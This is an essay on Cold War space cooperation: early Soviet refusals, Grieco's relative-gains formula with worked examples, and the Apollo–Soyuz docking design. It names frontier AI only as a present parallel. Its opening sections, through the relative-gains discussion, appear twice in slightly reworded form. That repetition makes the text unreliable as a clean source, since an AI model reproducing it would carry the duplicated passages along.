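# Space cooperation between rivals, from Apollo–Soyuz to the Wolf Amendment, and what it implies for frontier AI

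## Why rivals hold back from joint space projects, and the offers that failed before 1970

Space cooperation between rivals is joint work on spaceflight by states that regard each other as adversaries. The best-known example is the Apollo–Soyuz flight of July 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia went further and built a space station together with other partners. But since 2011, a clause in the law that funds NASA, the American civil space agency, has barred it from spending money on bilateral work with China without special authorization or certification. The clause is called the Wolf Amendment, after the congressman who wrote it. The American and Chinese governments now face a similar choice about whether to cooperate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The space record is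 one place to look for what lets rivals work together and what stops them.

From the first satellites in 1957 to the Moon landing in 1969, American officials repeatedly proposed joint work to the Soviet Union, which mostly ignored or refused the offers. The risks a state takes when it lets a rival near its space programme help explain why.

### What a rival can gain from a joint project

Spaceflight in those years was a prestige technology, one that a state develops partly to display its competence and standing. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter in a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, describes the launch as a humiliation as well as a danger for Americans. Prestige is harder to share than a practical benefit such as better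 weather forecasts, because only one state can be first into orbit. A state that expects to be first therefore gives up some prestige by cooperating.

Rockets are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The R-7 that carried Sputnik was an intercontinental missile with a satellite in place of the warhead. When John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in 1962, he rode an Atlas, which was also a missile. Sputnik's military meaning was clear without secret intelligence, because a state that could lift a satellite into orbit was well on the way to being able to drop a warhead on another continent.

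Rivals therefore worry about technology transfer, the passing of equipment, designs, data or know-how from one country to another, whether intended or not. Equipment is the most visible form. In 1945 the US Army shipped home the parts for about a hundred German V-2 missiles, and it later fired many of them in New Mexico. Design data, such as drawings, dimensions and test results, travels more easily but is less useful on its own. The Soviet Union had neither displayed its giant Moon rocket nor released any figures on it when the analyst Charles Vick pieced together a likeness in the early 1980s. He worked from the probable flight plan and a line drawing of what might have been the rocket's service tower. Such a likeness gives an outsider the rocket's rough size and layout, but not enough information to build one.

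Drawings alone do not convey know-how, the practical skill of designing, making or managing something. Christopher Kraft, director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, made this point about the Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft in his foreword to *The Partnership* (1978), Edward and Linda Ezell's NASA-sponsored history of the joint flight. He wrote that nobody could build either craft from a book or a factory visit, because each was the product of years of small steps and of a staff able to run a space programme from concept to operations. Kraft had a motive to play down the risk, since he was defending his own project against the charge that it gave away American technology. But the history of the V-2 tends to support his point. The US Army brought over Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues along with the missiles, which would have been much less useful without these people.

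If Kraft is right, the danger of a joint project depends more on what the partners do together, and for how long, than on whether they meet. Partners can exchange some data in a week of talks, but they pass on know-how when they spend years designing one machine in the same office. The most ambitious proposals for joint spaceflight would have required something close to that.

### Relative gains

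Rivals may refuse a deal even when both would come out ahead. The standard explanation in international relations is that states worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rival, rather than just how much they gain themselves.

Joseph Grieco gave the argument its best-known form in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was arguing against the neoliberal institutionalists, scholars who held that states can cooperate even with no authority above them to enforce their promises, and that international institutions help them do so. Their favourite model was the prisoner's dilemma. In a version from a political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses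 nothing and the other loses 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5 instead of 1. Over three rounds, each would lose 15 if both always defected but only 3 if both always cooperated, so players who expect to meet again have some reason not to cheat.

On this account, cheating is the only obstacle, and states should sign if repeated dealings or an institution that watches both sides can remove it. Grieco replied that a state may balk even at a deal it fully expects the other side to honour. His central claim, quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), is that a state will decline to join an arrangement, leave it, or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if that means giving up large gains of its own. With nobody to protect it, the state fears what a partner might one day do with the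 extra strength.

Grieco put the thought into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies, and higher between rivals.

A broad joint project might bring a state 10 and its rival 14, a gap of 4. If the state gives that gap a weight of k = 1, the project is worth 10 − 4 = 6, and the state signs. At k = 3 it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the state refuses, although it would have gained 10. The project's value reaches zero at k = 2.5. A narrower project might bring the state only 7 and its rival 8.

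| Project | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2.5 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (V = 10, W = 14) | 10 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Narrow (V = 7, W = 8) | 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |

A state that ignores its rival's share prefers the broad project. At k = 1 the two projects are equally good, and above that the narrow one is better, even though both countries gain less from it. When the rival gains more, a deal is worth having as long as k is below V/(W − V), which is 2.5 for the broad project and 7 for the narrow one. Negotiators who face a suspicious partner can therefore make the project more valuable to both sides or even out the shares, and evening out the shares helps more when k is high. Only the side that gets less needs persuading, since the rival's own sum for the broad project is 14 + 4k, which rises with k.

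The numbers are invented and leave out a good deal. There is no common unit for adding the value of a weather forecast to that of a missile secret. The state has to guess W from outside, and the rival may be hiding its weaknesses. Some of the rival's gain may come years later, when its engineers use a borrowed method in a way nobody foresaw. The sum also omits what happens if the state refuses.

Lieshout criticizes that last omission. A state may hate that its ally gains more and still join the alliance, because staying out means certain destruction. A state that would gain more than its partner also has no reason to sign if the status quo is better for it. He also shows that the formula is weaker than the claim it was meant to express. Grieco's prose implies that a state would refuse a deal that gave it 25 and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5,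 so the state accepts. I don't think this is fatal to Grieco's argument, because he can be read as claiming only that gaps in gains make deals harder.

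## Why rivals hold back from joint space projects, and the offers that failed before 1970

Space cooperation between rivals is joint work on spaceflight by states that regard each other as adversaries. The best-known example is the Apollo–Soyuz flight of July 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia cooperated much more closely and built a space station with other partners. But the United States has restricted cooperation with China. Since 2011, a clause in the law that funds NASA, the American civil space agency, has barred it from spending money on bilateral work with China without special authorization or certification. The clause is called the Wolf Amendment, after the congressman who wrote it. The American and Chinese governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models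 at a given time, and the history of space cooperation may help show what lets rivals work together and what stops them.

From the first satellites in 1957 to the Moon landing in 1969, American officials repeatedly proposed joint space work to the Soviet Union, which mostly ignored or refused the offers. The risks a state takes when it lets a rival near its space programme help explain why.

### What a rival can gain from a joint project

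Spaceflight in those years was a prestige technology, one that a state develops partly to display its competence and standing to others. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter in a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, describes how Americans took the launch as a humiliation as well as a danger. Prestige is harder to share than a practical benefit such as better weather forecasts, because only one state can be first into orbit. A state that expects to be first therefore gives up some prestige by cooperating.

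Rockets are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The R-7 that carried Sputnik was an intercontinental missile with a satellite in place of the warhead. John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, flew in 1962 on an Atlas, which was also a missile. Sputnik's military meaning was clear without secret intelligence, because a state that could put a satellite into orbit was well on the way to being able to hit another continent with a warhead.

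Rivals worry that joint projects will lead to technology transfer, the passing of equipment, designs, data or know-how from one country to another, intentionally or not. Equipment is the most visible form. In 1945 the US Army shipped home the parts for about a hundred German V-2 missiles and later fired many of them in New Mexico. Design data (drawings, dimensions, test results) travels more easily but is less useful on its own. The Soviet Union kept its giant Moon rocket off display and released no figures on it, yet by the early 1980s the analyst Charles Vick had pieced together a likeness from the probable flight plan and a line drawing of what might have been its service tower. Such a likeness gives an outsider the rocket's rough size and layout, but not enough information to build one.

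A rival who obtained the drawings would still lack know-how, the practical skill in designing, making or managing something. Christopher Kraft, director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, made this point about the Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft in his foreword to *The Partnership* (1978), Edward and Linda Ezell's NASA-sponsored history of the joint flight. He wrote that nobody could build either craft from a book or a factory visit, because each was the product of years of small steps and of a staff able to run a space programme from concept to operations. Kraft had a motive for playing down the risk, since he was defending his own project against the charge that it gave technology away. But the history of the V-2 tends to support him. The US Army brought over Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues along with the missiles, which would have been worth much less without them.

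If Kraft is right, the danger of a joint project depends more on what the partners do together, and for how long, than on whether they meet. Partners exchange some data in a week of talks, but they pass on know-how when they spend years designing one machine in the same office. The most ambitious proposals for joint spaceflight would have required something close to that.

### Relative gains

A state may refuse a deal even when both sides would benefit. The standard explanation in international relations is concern about relative gains, which measure how much a state gains compared with its rival rather than how much it gains in itself.

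Joseph Grieco gave the argument its best-known form in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He wrote it against the neoliberal institutionalists, scholars who held that states can cooperate even with no authority above them to enforce their promises, and that international institutions help them do so. Their favourite model was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in a political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, he loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both defect and lose 5 instead of 1. Over three rounds, each would lose 15 if both kept defecting but only 3 if both kept cooperating, so players who expect to keep meeting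 have some reason not to cheat.

In this account, cheating is the only obstacle, and the states should sign once it is removed by repeated dealings or by an institution that watches both sides. Grieco replied that a state may balk even at a deal it fully expects the other side to honour. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes the central claim that a state will decline to join an arrangement, leave it, or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if that means giving up large gains of its own. With nobody to protect it, a state fears what a partner might one day do with the extra strength.

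Grieco put the thought into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies.

A broad joint project might bring a state 10 and its rival 14, a gap of 4. At k = 1, the project's value to the state, U, is 10 − 4 = 6, and the state signs. At k = 3, U is 10 − 12 = −2, and the state refuses, even though it would have gained 10. U turns negative once k passes 2.5. A narrower project might bring the state only 7 and its rival 8.

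| Project | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2.5 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (V = 10, W = 14) | 10 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Narrow (V = 7, W = 8) | 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |

A state that ignores its rival's share prefers the broad project. At k = 1 it values the two projects equally, and above that it prefers the narrow one, even though both countries gain less from it. When the rival gains more, a deal is worth having as long as k is below V/(W − V), which is 2.5 for the broad project and 7 for the narrow one. Negotiators with a suspicious partner can therefore try to make the project more valuable to both sides or to even out the shares, and evening out the shares helps more when k is high. The side that gains less is the one that needs persuading, since the rival values the broad project at 14 + 4k, where k is the rival's own weight on the gap, and that value only rises as k increases.

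These numbers are invented. A weather forecast and a missile secret have no common unit, so their values can't be added. The state has to guess W from outside, and the rival may be hiding its weaknesses. Some of the rival's gain may come years later, when its engineers use a borrowed method in a way nobody foresaw. The sum also leaves out what happens if the state says no.

Lieshout criticizes that last omission. A state may hate that its ally gains more and still join the alliance, because staying out means certain destruction. And a state that would gain more than its partner has no reason to sign if the status quo is better. Lieshout also shows that the formula allows deals that Grieco's prose seems to rule out. If a state gains 25 and its partner 60, the prose implies that the state will refuse. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. This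 doesn't refute Grieco, who can be read as claiming only that gaps make deals harder. But whether a state accepts the smaller gain then depends on the size of k, which the formula doesn't specify.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, grants that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argues that they matter much less when there are more than two competitors. A state that falls slightly behind its partner can still pull ahead of everyone else. Suppose we add to the calculation above a third rival that stays out of the broad project and gains nothing, and the state compares itself with the average of its two rivals. That average is 7 and the state's own gain is 10, so the gap now favours the state and the project is worth more than 10 at any positive k. Human spaceflight in the 1960s had exactly two competitors, so Kennedy's negotiators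 faced the case in which Snidal and Grieco agree that relative gains impede cooperation.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objects that the two camps simply assumed different preferences, with states caring about the gap in one camp's theory but not in the other's. He ties k, the weight a state gives to that gap, to the constraints the state faces. A rival's extra gain is alarming when the rival could turn it into a military advantage, and much less so when it could not. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* concludes from Powell's later work that scholars had been treating concern for relative gains as a cause when it is an effect that needs explaining.

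Grieco did not concede in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and he called Powell's model constructive but said it missed other sources of sensitivity to gaps in gains. He may be right, but Powell's version is still more useful for space projects because it lets k, the weight a government puts on a gap, vary with what the states share. American cloud pictures did not make a Soviet meteorologist a threat to anybody, but a Soviet engineer who had learned how to guide a rocket more accurately could be one. A government could sensibly put a low weight on the first gap and a very high weight on the second, even with the same rival in the same year.

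The same blog post raises a further, more basic objection from bargaining theory, that all gains are relative because states quarrel over goods they must divide, as two people might divide a dollar. That seems wrong for weather data, which both sides can use in full, but it fits prestige rather well. There could be only one first Moon landing, and a joint one would have split the credit.

### The first refusals, 1957–1961

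Scientists made the first attempt at cooperation during the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and brought together tens of thousands of them to study the Earth, the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. American scientists had proposed adding satellites to the programme at a planning conference in Rome in 1954, and both the United States and the Soviet Union planned to launch one. The Soviet side insisted on restricting what participants would exchange about space, and it complied poorly even with the reduced requirements. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes from 1959, later wrote that it gave virtually no substantive advance information about its satellites and rockets. It released only a limited quantity of already analysed findings, of the sort that scientific journals print anyway.

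Sputnik's launch immediately made the Americans compete harder. But in the 1958 law that founded NASA, Congress directed the agency both to preserve the American role as a leader in space and to cooperate with other nations.

Frutkin set down NASA's rules for foreign partners in his book *International Cooperation in Space* (1965). Each government names one central agency to handle the joint work. The partners agree on specific projects, never on a general programme of cooperation, and each pays for its own contribution. The project must be of scientific interest to both, and they publish the results. NASA designed these rules with friendly countries in mind, but they would probably suit a suspicious one too. No money changes hands, so nobody has to subsidize a rival's engineers, and a partner that fails to deliver spoils only one project.

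John F. Kennedy proposed broader cooperation soon after taking office. In his State of the Union message of 30 January 1961, he invited all nations, including the Soviet Union, to join in a weather prediction programme, a communications satellite programme and preparations for sending probes to Mars and Venus. He told Congress that the United States was ahead in the science and technology of space, while the Soviet Union was ahead in lifting heavy vehicles into orbit. He meant this as an argument for pooling their strengths, but it also showed why cooperation was difficult, because each side would have been helping the other with what it lacked, and the Soviet contribution, lifting power, was what a missile force depends on.

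A panel under Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, drew up several concrete proposals, but the Soviets showed no interest in any of them. On 25 May Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Less than two weeks later, he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna and suggested that the two countries go together. Khrushchev answered that disarmament had to come first.

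His answer was an example of linkage, which makes cooperation in one field depend on a rival's conduct in others. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* treats linkage as a major reason the early proposals failed. American officials hoped to keep space separate from the rest of the relationship and let cooperation there build goodwill in other areas. Soviet officials held that the larger disputes, above all over disarmament, had to be settled first.

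### What Dryden and Blagonravov agreed

The Soviet position softened in late 1961, while the Berlin crisis and the break with the Chinese Communist Party were changing Moscow's whole stance towards the United States. At the Soviet party congress that October, officials began to talk about cooperating with other nations in trade, culture, science and technology. In February 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to congratulate him on Glenn's three orbits and suggested that the two powers work together more closely in space.

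Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then met for a series of talks. The Cuban missile crisis interrupted them in October 1962, but by December the two agencies had an agreement. It provided for coordinated national efforts in meteorology, the study of the Earth's magnetic field, and experiments in satellite communication. A permanent line between Washington and Moscow, called the "cold line", would carry weather data from satellites. A further agreement provided for a joint publication on space biology and medicine.

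This was about as safe as a joint project can be, because each country would fly its own satellites on its own rockets and share only measurements. It was the narrow deal from the worked example, with small and fairly even gains, and it kept to Frutkin's rules.

The results were still poor. The weather data reached American scientists late and was of lower quality than they had expected. The two sides exchanged no satellite data on the magnetosphere, the region of space dominated by Earth's magnetic field. In the communications experiment, the Soviet side received signals but declined to transmit any. The study on biology and medicine did not come out until 1975, largely because Soviet replies could take up to two years.

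The Soviet refusal to transmit looks like plain unwillingness, since a station that only listens learns something and reveals very little. The trouble with the weather data is harder to explain. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* blames Soviet intransigence but also inadequate Soviet equipment for processing data, and Washington could not easily tell which was responsible. Dryden believed that Soviet secrecy had prevented anything more ambitious. Frutkin's rules could limit what a partner gained from a project but could not make the partner contribute.

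### The Moon offer of 1963 and the answer from Congress

Kennedy made another, much larger offer on 20 September 1963, when he proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He asked why the first flight there should be a matter of national competition. The Soviet government never formally accepted, and Kennedy died two months after the speech.

Kennedy's proposal had little in common with the Dryden–Blagonravov agreement. He did not specify what a joint landing would involve, and it could have meant anything from dividing up the tracking stations to flying a Soviet crew in an American lander. The most ambitious version would have required engineers from both countries to spend years designing parts of one system together, and such work transfers know-how. It would also have made the two countries share the prestige that each was spending money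 to win.

In December 1963, Congress attached a condition, called an appropriations rider, to the act that funded NASA for the 1964 fiscal year. The rider barred NASA from using those funds to take part in a joint manned lunar landing with any other country unless Congress consented.

In both the 1963 rider and the Wolf Amendment, Congress used its control of NASA's budget to take a decision about a rival out of the agency's hands, while allowing exceptions. But the rider barred only one project, with any country, and left NASA free to keep exchanging weather data with Moscow, whereas the Wolf Amendment restricts almost any bilateral project with one country. Lawmakers in 1963 wanted to protect Apollo, not to cut off contact with the Soviet Union.

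The rider also complicates the usual account, in which the Soviets rejected generous American offers. If Khrushchev had accepted that winter, the American president would have needed permission from Congress to spend NASA's money on a joint landing, and he might well have failed to get it. Soviet officials would have had some grounds for doubting that the offer was serious.

Lyndon Johnson's administration scaled back its ambitions for cooperation. In a January 1964 report, NASA's administrator, James Webb, urged caution about large initiatives, and officials returned to small first steps through the existing channel between NASA and the Soviet Academy. Soviet weather data eventually began to flow along the cold line, which had stood idle for years. In 1967 both countries joined the Outer Space Treaty, the basic agreement on the law of space. Legal rules were easier to agree on than joint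 missions because they did not require either country to open its factories to the other. Soviet officials continued to reject, ignore or sidestep more substantial proposals. The war in Vietnam also hindered cooperation, as did the tougher line taken by Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, who had replaced Khrushchev in 1964.

### Secrecy, the early lead, or the military?

American participants tended to blame Soviet secrecy, and they had good evidence for it, including the restricted agreements of the Geophysical Year and Dryden's impressions from the talks. But secrecy is an incomplete explanation unless we also know what the Soviet officials were hiding.

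The Soviet Union held back partly because it did not clearly separate its civilian space programme from its military one, whereas the United States deliberately kept the two apart. An American scientist could discuss a NASA satellite without saying much about missiles, but a Soviet scientist in the same conversation would soon be talking about military matters, so it was safest to say nothing. On this reading, the Soviet programme's military character caused much of its secrecy, so the two are not competing explanations.

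Sergei Khrushchev, the Soviet leader's son, said decades later that his father had turned down the joint Moon flight in 1961 because working together would have shown the Americans how weak the Soviet Union was, and that by the autumn of 1963 he was ready to reconsider. This is one man's memory of private conversations, but it fits the period, when the Soviet Union greatly exaggerated its missile strength. If it is accurate, the main risk was that American visitors would learn they had less to fear, rather than that they would learn design secrets. Even a clean technical interface cannot protect a state against that risk.

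The early Soviet lead explains less of the Soviet Union's reluctance to cooperate than one might expect. Having launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first man into orbit in 1961, it had little reason to share the credit. But it agreed to cooperate in 1962, while its rockets could still lift more than American ones, and it kept refusing in the later 1960s, after the Americans had caught up and then overtaken it. Throughout those years, either side might still have won the race to the Moon, and a joint flight meant giving up that chance. Soviet engineers were working on their own manned landing until repeated failures of their giant rocket eventually stopped them.

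The military explanation is also insufficient on its own. The Soviet programme was as military in 1975, when the two countries docked in orbit, as it had been in 1961, but Soviet willingness to cooperate rose in late 1961 and 1962 and fell again under Brezhnev and Kosygin. These changes follow the general state of relations with the United States much more closely than they follow changes in the rockets. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* criticises theorists for using a constant to explain something that varies, and the same criticism applies here. Most likely, the military character of the programme and the secrecy around it limited how much the Soviet side would ever share, while politics determined whether it would share even that much in a given year.

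Kraft adds a more practical reason, which political accounts tend to leave out. In the early 1960s, the spacecraft for ambitious missions were barely past the design stage, so cooperation would have meant developing a new one jointly, across two very different engineering traditions. That would have made the 1963 Moon offer very hard to carry out, even between friendly countries. By the end of the decade, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a craft that had flown, and they could at least consider bringing the two together in orbit.

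The evidence for all of this is limited, because the record of the 1960s is mostly American. When Ezell and Ezell asked for Soviet help with their history in the 1970s, the Soviet side replied politely but firmly that it did not wish to discuss history. American witnesses could see that their counterparts were withholding things but were much less able to tell why, so "secrecy" may be partly a label for reasons they could not see.

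## Apollo–Soyuz, 1970–1975: how two spacecraft docked with little exchange of technology

In May 1970 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to develop a common docking mechanism for the two countries' crewed spacecraft. The stated purpose was to let either country rescue the other's crew in orbit. An American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975, after engineers from both sides had spent weeks at a time in each other's laboratories. Yet each country designed and built its own spacecraft and its own half of the docking gear. Most of what the engineers told each other concerned the parts of the two craft that would touch, or ways one could endanger the other.

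### From private letters to a summit

Thomas Paine, who ran NASA when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, believed that the United States and the Soviet Union would eventually have to work together in space. He raised the idea with Richard Nixon and his advisers in 1969, and they encouraged him to pursue his Soviet contacts (Ezell and Ezell). Paine exchanged letters with Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and only a few people at NASA knew about them. In July 1970 Nixon decided that diplomats and technical agencies should pursue space cooperation at the same time, according to the National Security Council's *International Space Cooperation* (1970). An American team flew to Moscow that October for the first talks on docking.

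In January 1971 NASA and the Soviet Academy reached a broader agreement. Soviet officials wanted general wording, but the Americans remembered how little had come of the Dryden–Blagonravov agreement and held out for goals as specific as possible. The new agreement covered weather satellites and weather rockets, studies of the natural environment, space medicine and biology, and the exploration of the planets, the Moon and the space around the Earth. The two sides also agreed to exchange lunar samples that Apollo crews and the Soviet Union's robotic Luna probes had already brought back. The trade was roughly even, since each country gave up a little of what it had for something it lacked, and neither could learn how to build rockets from the samples.

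During the same visit, as Ezell and Ezell describe, George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, suggested to Keldysh that the engineers design for the existing Apollo and Soyuz craft instead of for future ones. This changed the project from a technical standard for later spacecraft into a flight that could take place within a few years. For a time the planners expected Apollo to dock with Salyut, the Soviet space station, but by July 1972 they had switched to a Soyuz.

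Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made the flight official on 24 May 1972, when they signed a five-year intergovernmental agreement on space at their Moscow summit. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, one article called for a joint system that would let the two countries' spacecraft dock in orbit. The Soviet draft had included communications satellites, but Ezell and Ezell report that Low had them removed because they were a commercial business in the United States and NASA had no power to negotiate for private companies. The space agreement was one of 11 on scientific and technical cooperation that the two governments signed between 1972 and 1974, on subjects ranging from artificial hearts to housing.

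### Docking failures or détente?

It is unclear why the Soviet Union agreed in 1970 after refusing for most of the previous decade. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* includes two explanations from observers at the time.

Some thought the Soviet programme needed help with docking. In 1968 the crewed Soyuz 3 approached the uncrewed Soyuz 2, apparently intending to dock, but never did. In October 1969 three crewed Soyuz craft flew at once, and observers expected two of them to dock, but they also failed to. With this record, the Soviet Union might well have wanted a closer look at American docking methods.

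There are reasons to doubt that this was the main motive. Soviet crews had already docked Soyuz 4 with Soyuz 5 in 1969 and moved between them. When the two sides compared designs in 1971, the Soviet design was more developed. The joint project dealt mainly with what happens after two craft touch, whereas Soyuz 2 and 3 never made contact. In August 1974, four years into the joint work, Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Salyut station because its automatic approach system malfunctioned, and the Apollo–Soyuz flight did not use that system. Soviet officials may still have hoped in 1970 to learn more about American rendezvous methods than they did.

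The other explanation is détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers that began in the late 1960s. The two countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and opened talks on limiting strategic arms in 1969. On this view, Soviet leaders wanted a joint flight because it would improve their image at home and abroad. Soviet writers attributed the change almost entirely to better relations with Washington. That was the official line, but it fits the 1960s, when Soviet willingness to cooperate rose and fell with the general state of relations.

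The Moon landing had also changed what a joint flight would do for Soviet prestige. Before July 1969, sharing a mission meant giving up a chance to win. Afterwards the race was over, though Soviet officials denied there had been one, and a joint flight would let the Soviet Union appear beside the winner as an equal. Détente and the loss of the race explain the timing better than the docking failures do. The failures may help explain why docking was the large project Moscow accepted out of everything Washington had proposed.

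### One interface, two mechanisms

Apollo and Soyuz already had docking systems, but these worked by fitting a probe on one craft into a cone on the other, so two craft with probes could not dock. A rescue ship needed an androgynous docking system, in which both halves are alike and either craft can take the active role.

Caldwell Johnson, an engineer at NASA's centre in Houston, had described one such system to the Soviets on his first trip to Moscow. Each craft would carry a ring with protruding guides, and the guides on one ring would slide between those on the other. In June 1971 he discussed it with a mixed group of eight engineers, only one of whom spoke both English and Russian. The rest relied on sketches and hand gestures. According to Ezell and Ezell, the Soviet engineers explained that the mechanism could not be more than 1.3 metres across. Anything wider would need new aerodynamic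 tests and a new launch shroud, the shell that protects a spacecraft on its way up.

Johnson returned to Moscow in November with films of a working model and found that Vladimir Syromyatnikov, his Soviet counterpart, had been developing a variation on the American idea for about a year. They disagreed mainly about the number of guides and the type of shock absorber, and both choices were sensible given the parts each side knew how to build. The Americans wanted four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers. The most likely failure in a hydraulic system was a leak that made one absorber collapse on impact, and losing one mattered less if there were eight. Syromyatnikov wanted three guides and six electromechanical absorbers. The most likely failure in his system was a pair of absorbers jamming, so fewer pairs meant fewer chances of a jam.

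The two sides started from the Soviet design because, according to Johnson, the Soviets had already invested a good deal in theirs and the Americans very little. The capture latches, which make the first connection, followed the Houston design. The structural latches, which hold the craft firmly together, followed a Soviet pattern that had already worked on Soyuz and Salyut. Each country could design its own shock absorbers however it liked, as long as they could take the load.

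The two sides therefore exchanged some technology in designing the interface. Houston contributed the idea of the ring and guides, and Moscow contributed the hooks. Even the teams that did the work could disagree about who had learned from whom. Ezell and Ezell note that Syromyatnikov later called the American mechanism "a copy of an existing Soviet design" and complained that it had often caused trouble. He did not mention where the basic concept had come from.

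In the spring of 1972, American and Soviet engineers drew four sheets of drawings together in Houston. Ezell and Ezell report that the drawings changed only slightly through five later revisions. They became part of the interface specification, the agreed description of how the two separately built systems had to fit and work together. The specification fixed details such as the shape of the guides and the positions of the latches, and left each side to design the machinery behind them. Swan, an engineer at Rockwell, which built the American mechanism, describes the result in *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System* as two distinctly different sets of hardware that met the same requirements.

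### How the docking worked

One craft took the active role and the other stayed passive. The sequence ran as follows:

1. The active craft extended its guide ring towards the passive craft, which kept its own ring pulled in.
2. On contact, the three guides on each ring slid between those on the other and steered the craft into line. Three latches on the active ring caught the body of the passive craft, while the shock absorbers took up the force of the impact. The craft now had a loose connection, called soft dock.
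3. An electric motor on the active craft reeled in the ring and drew the two hulls together. Pins on each hull entered sockets on the other and corrected any remaining misalignment.
4. Eight hooks on the active craft gripped eight on the passive one. This was hard dock. Pairs of seals on the two hulls pressed against each other and made the tunnel between them airtight.

To undock, the active craft released its hooks and latches, and springs pushed the two apart. In an emergency the passive craft could release its own hooks, so neither crew had to rely on the other's machinery to get away. The engineers wanted this for safety, but it also suited two governments that did not trust each other.

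The crews needed more than an airtight tunnel to visit each other, because their cabins had different atmospheres. Soyuz normally carried nitrogen and oxygen at sea-level pressure, 760 millimetres of mercury, while Apollo carried pure oxygen at about 260. A cosmonaut who went straight from Soyuz into Apollo would have risked the bends, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms painful bubbles as the pressure drops.

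NASA addressed this with a new docking module, a cylinder about three metres long and one and a half wide, which Apollo carried on its nose. It served as an airlock with room for two people in spacesuits. The crew could close both hatches, match the pressure inside to the cabin they were about to enter, and then open the hatch on that side. The Soviets also agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about 520 millimetres of mercury while the craft were docked, so the pressure fell about twofold on the way to Apollo instead of nearly threefold. NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project* explains that this let the crew skip a long wait in the airlock breathing pure oxygen to clear nitrogen from their bodies.

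Both sides made changes to solve the problem, but the Americans built much more. The Soviets added equipment to adjust the pressure in a spacecraft already in series production, while NASA had to develop, test and launch an entire new module.

### Working groups and joint tests

Glynn Lunney of NASA and Konstantin Bushuyev of the Soviet Academy directed the project as equals. Joint working groups under them covered the mission plan, control and docking aids, the docking mechanism, communications and tracking, and life support and crew transfer. The number of groups rose from three to five in July 1972. The groups recorded their agreements in Interacting Equipment Documents, written in English and Russian with metric units.

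The work was slow. An American chairman complained in his notes that translations could not be trusted and that everything took about twice as long to say in Russian. Another found that diagrams often cleared up at once the confusion that written text had caused. Lunney compared dealing with the Soviet specialists to breaking in a new contractor. NASA could give a contractor orders, but Ezell and Ezell point out that neither side could give orders to the other, so they had to negotiate every engineering decision that affected both.

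Kraft estimated that only about a hundred Americans and at most two hundred Soviet managers, engineers, pilots and technicians met one another.

As with the design, the two sides tested together anything that affected the interface, and each tested the rest alone. Joint testing began in Moscow in December 1972 with two-fifths-scale models, one built in each country, and moved on to full-size hardware in the United States. In the summer of 1974, a simulator in Houston brought the Soviet and American mechanisms together at different speeds and angles, and at temperatures from −40 to 70 degrees Celsius. That autumn, the teams joined the flight units in Moscow. Ezell and Ezell count six major joint tests over two years, which took more than 33 weeks.

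The tests exposed faults that neither side could have hidden from the other. During the Houston trials, a Soviet unit gave odd readings in the cold and then leaked oil in the heat. The testers found anti-rust grease that should have been removed from inside the shock absorber rods. The unit worked once they cleaned out the grease.

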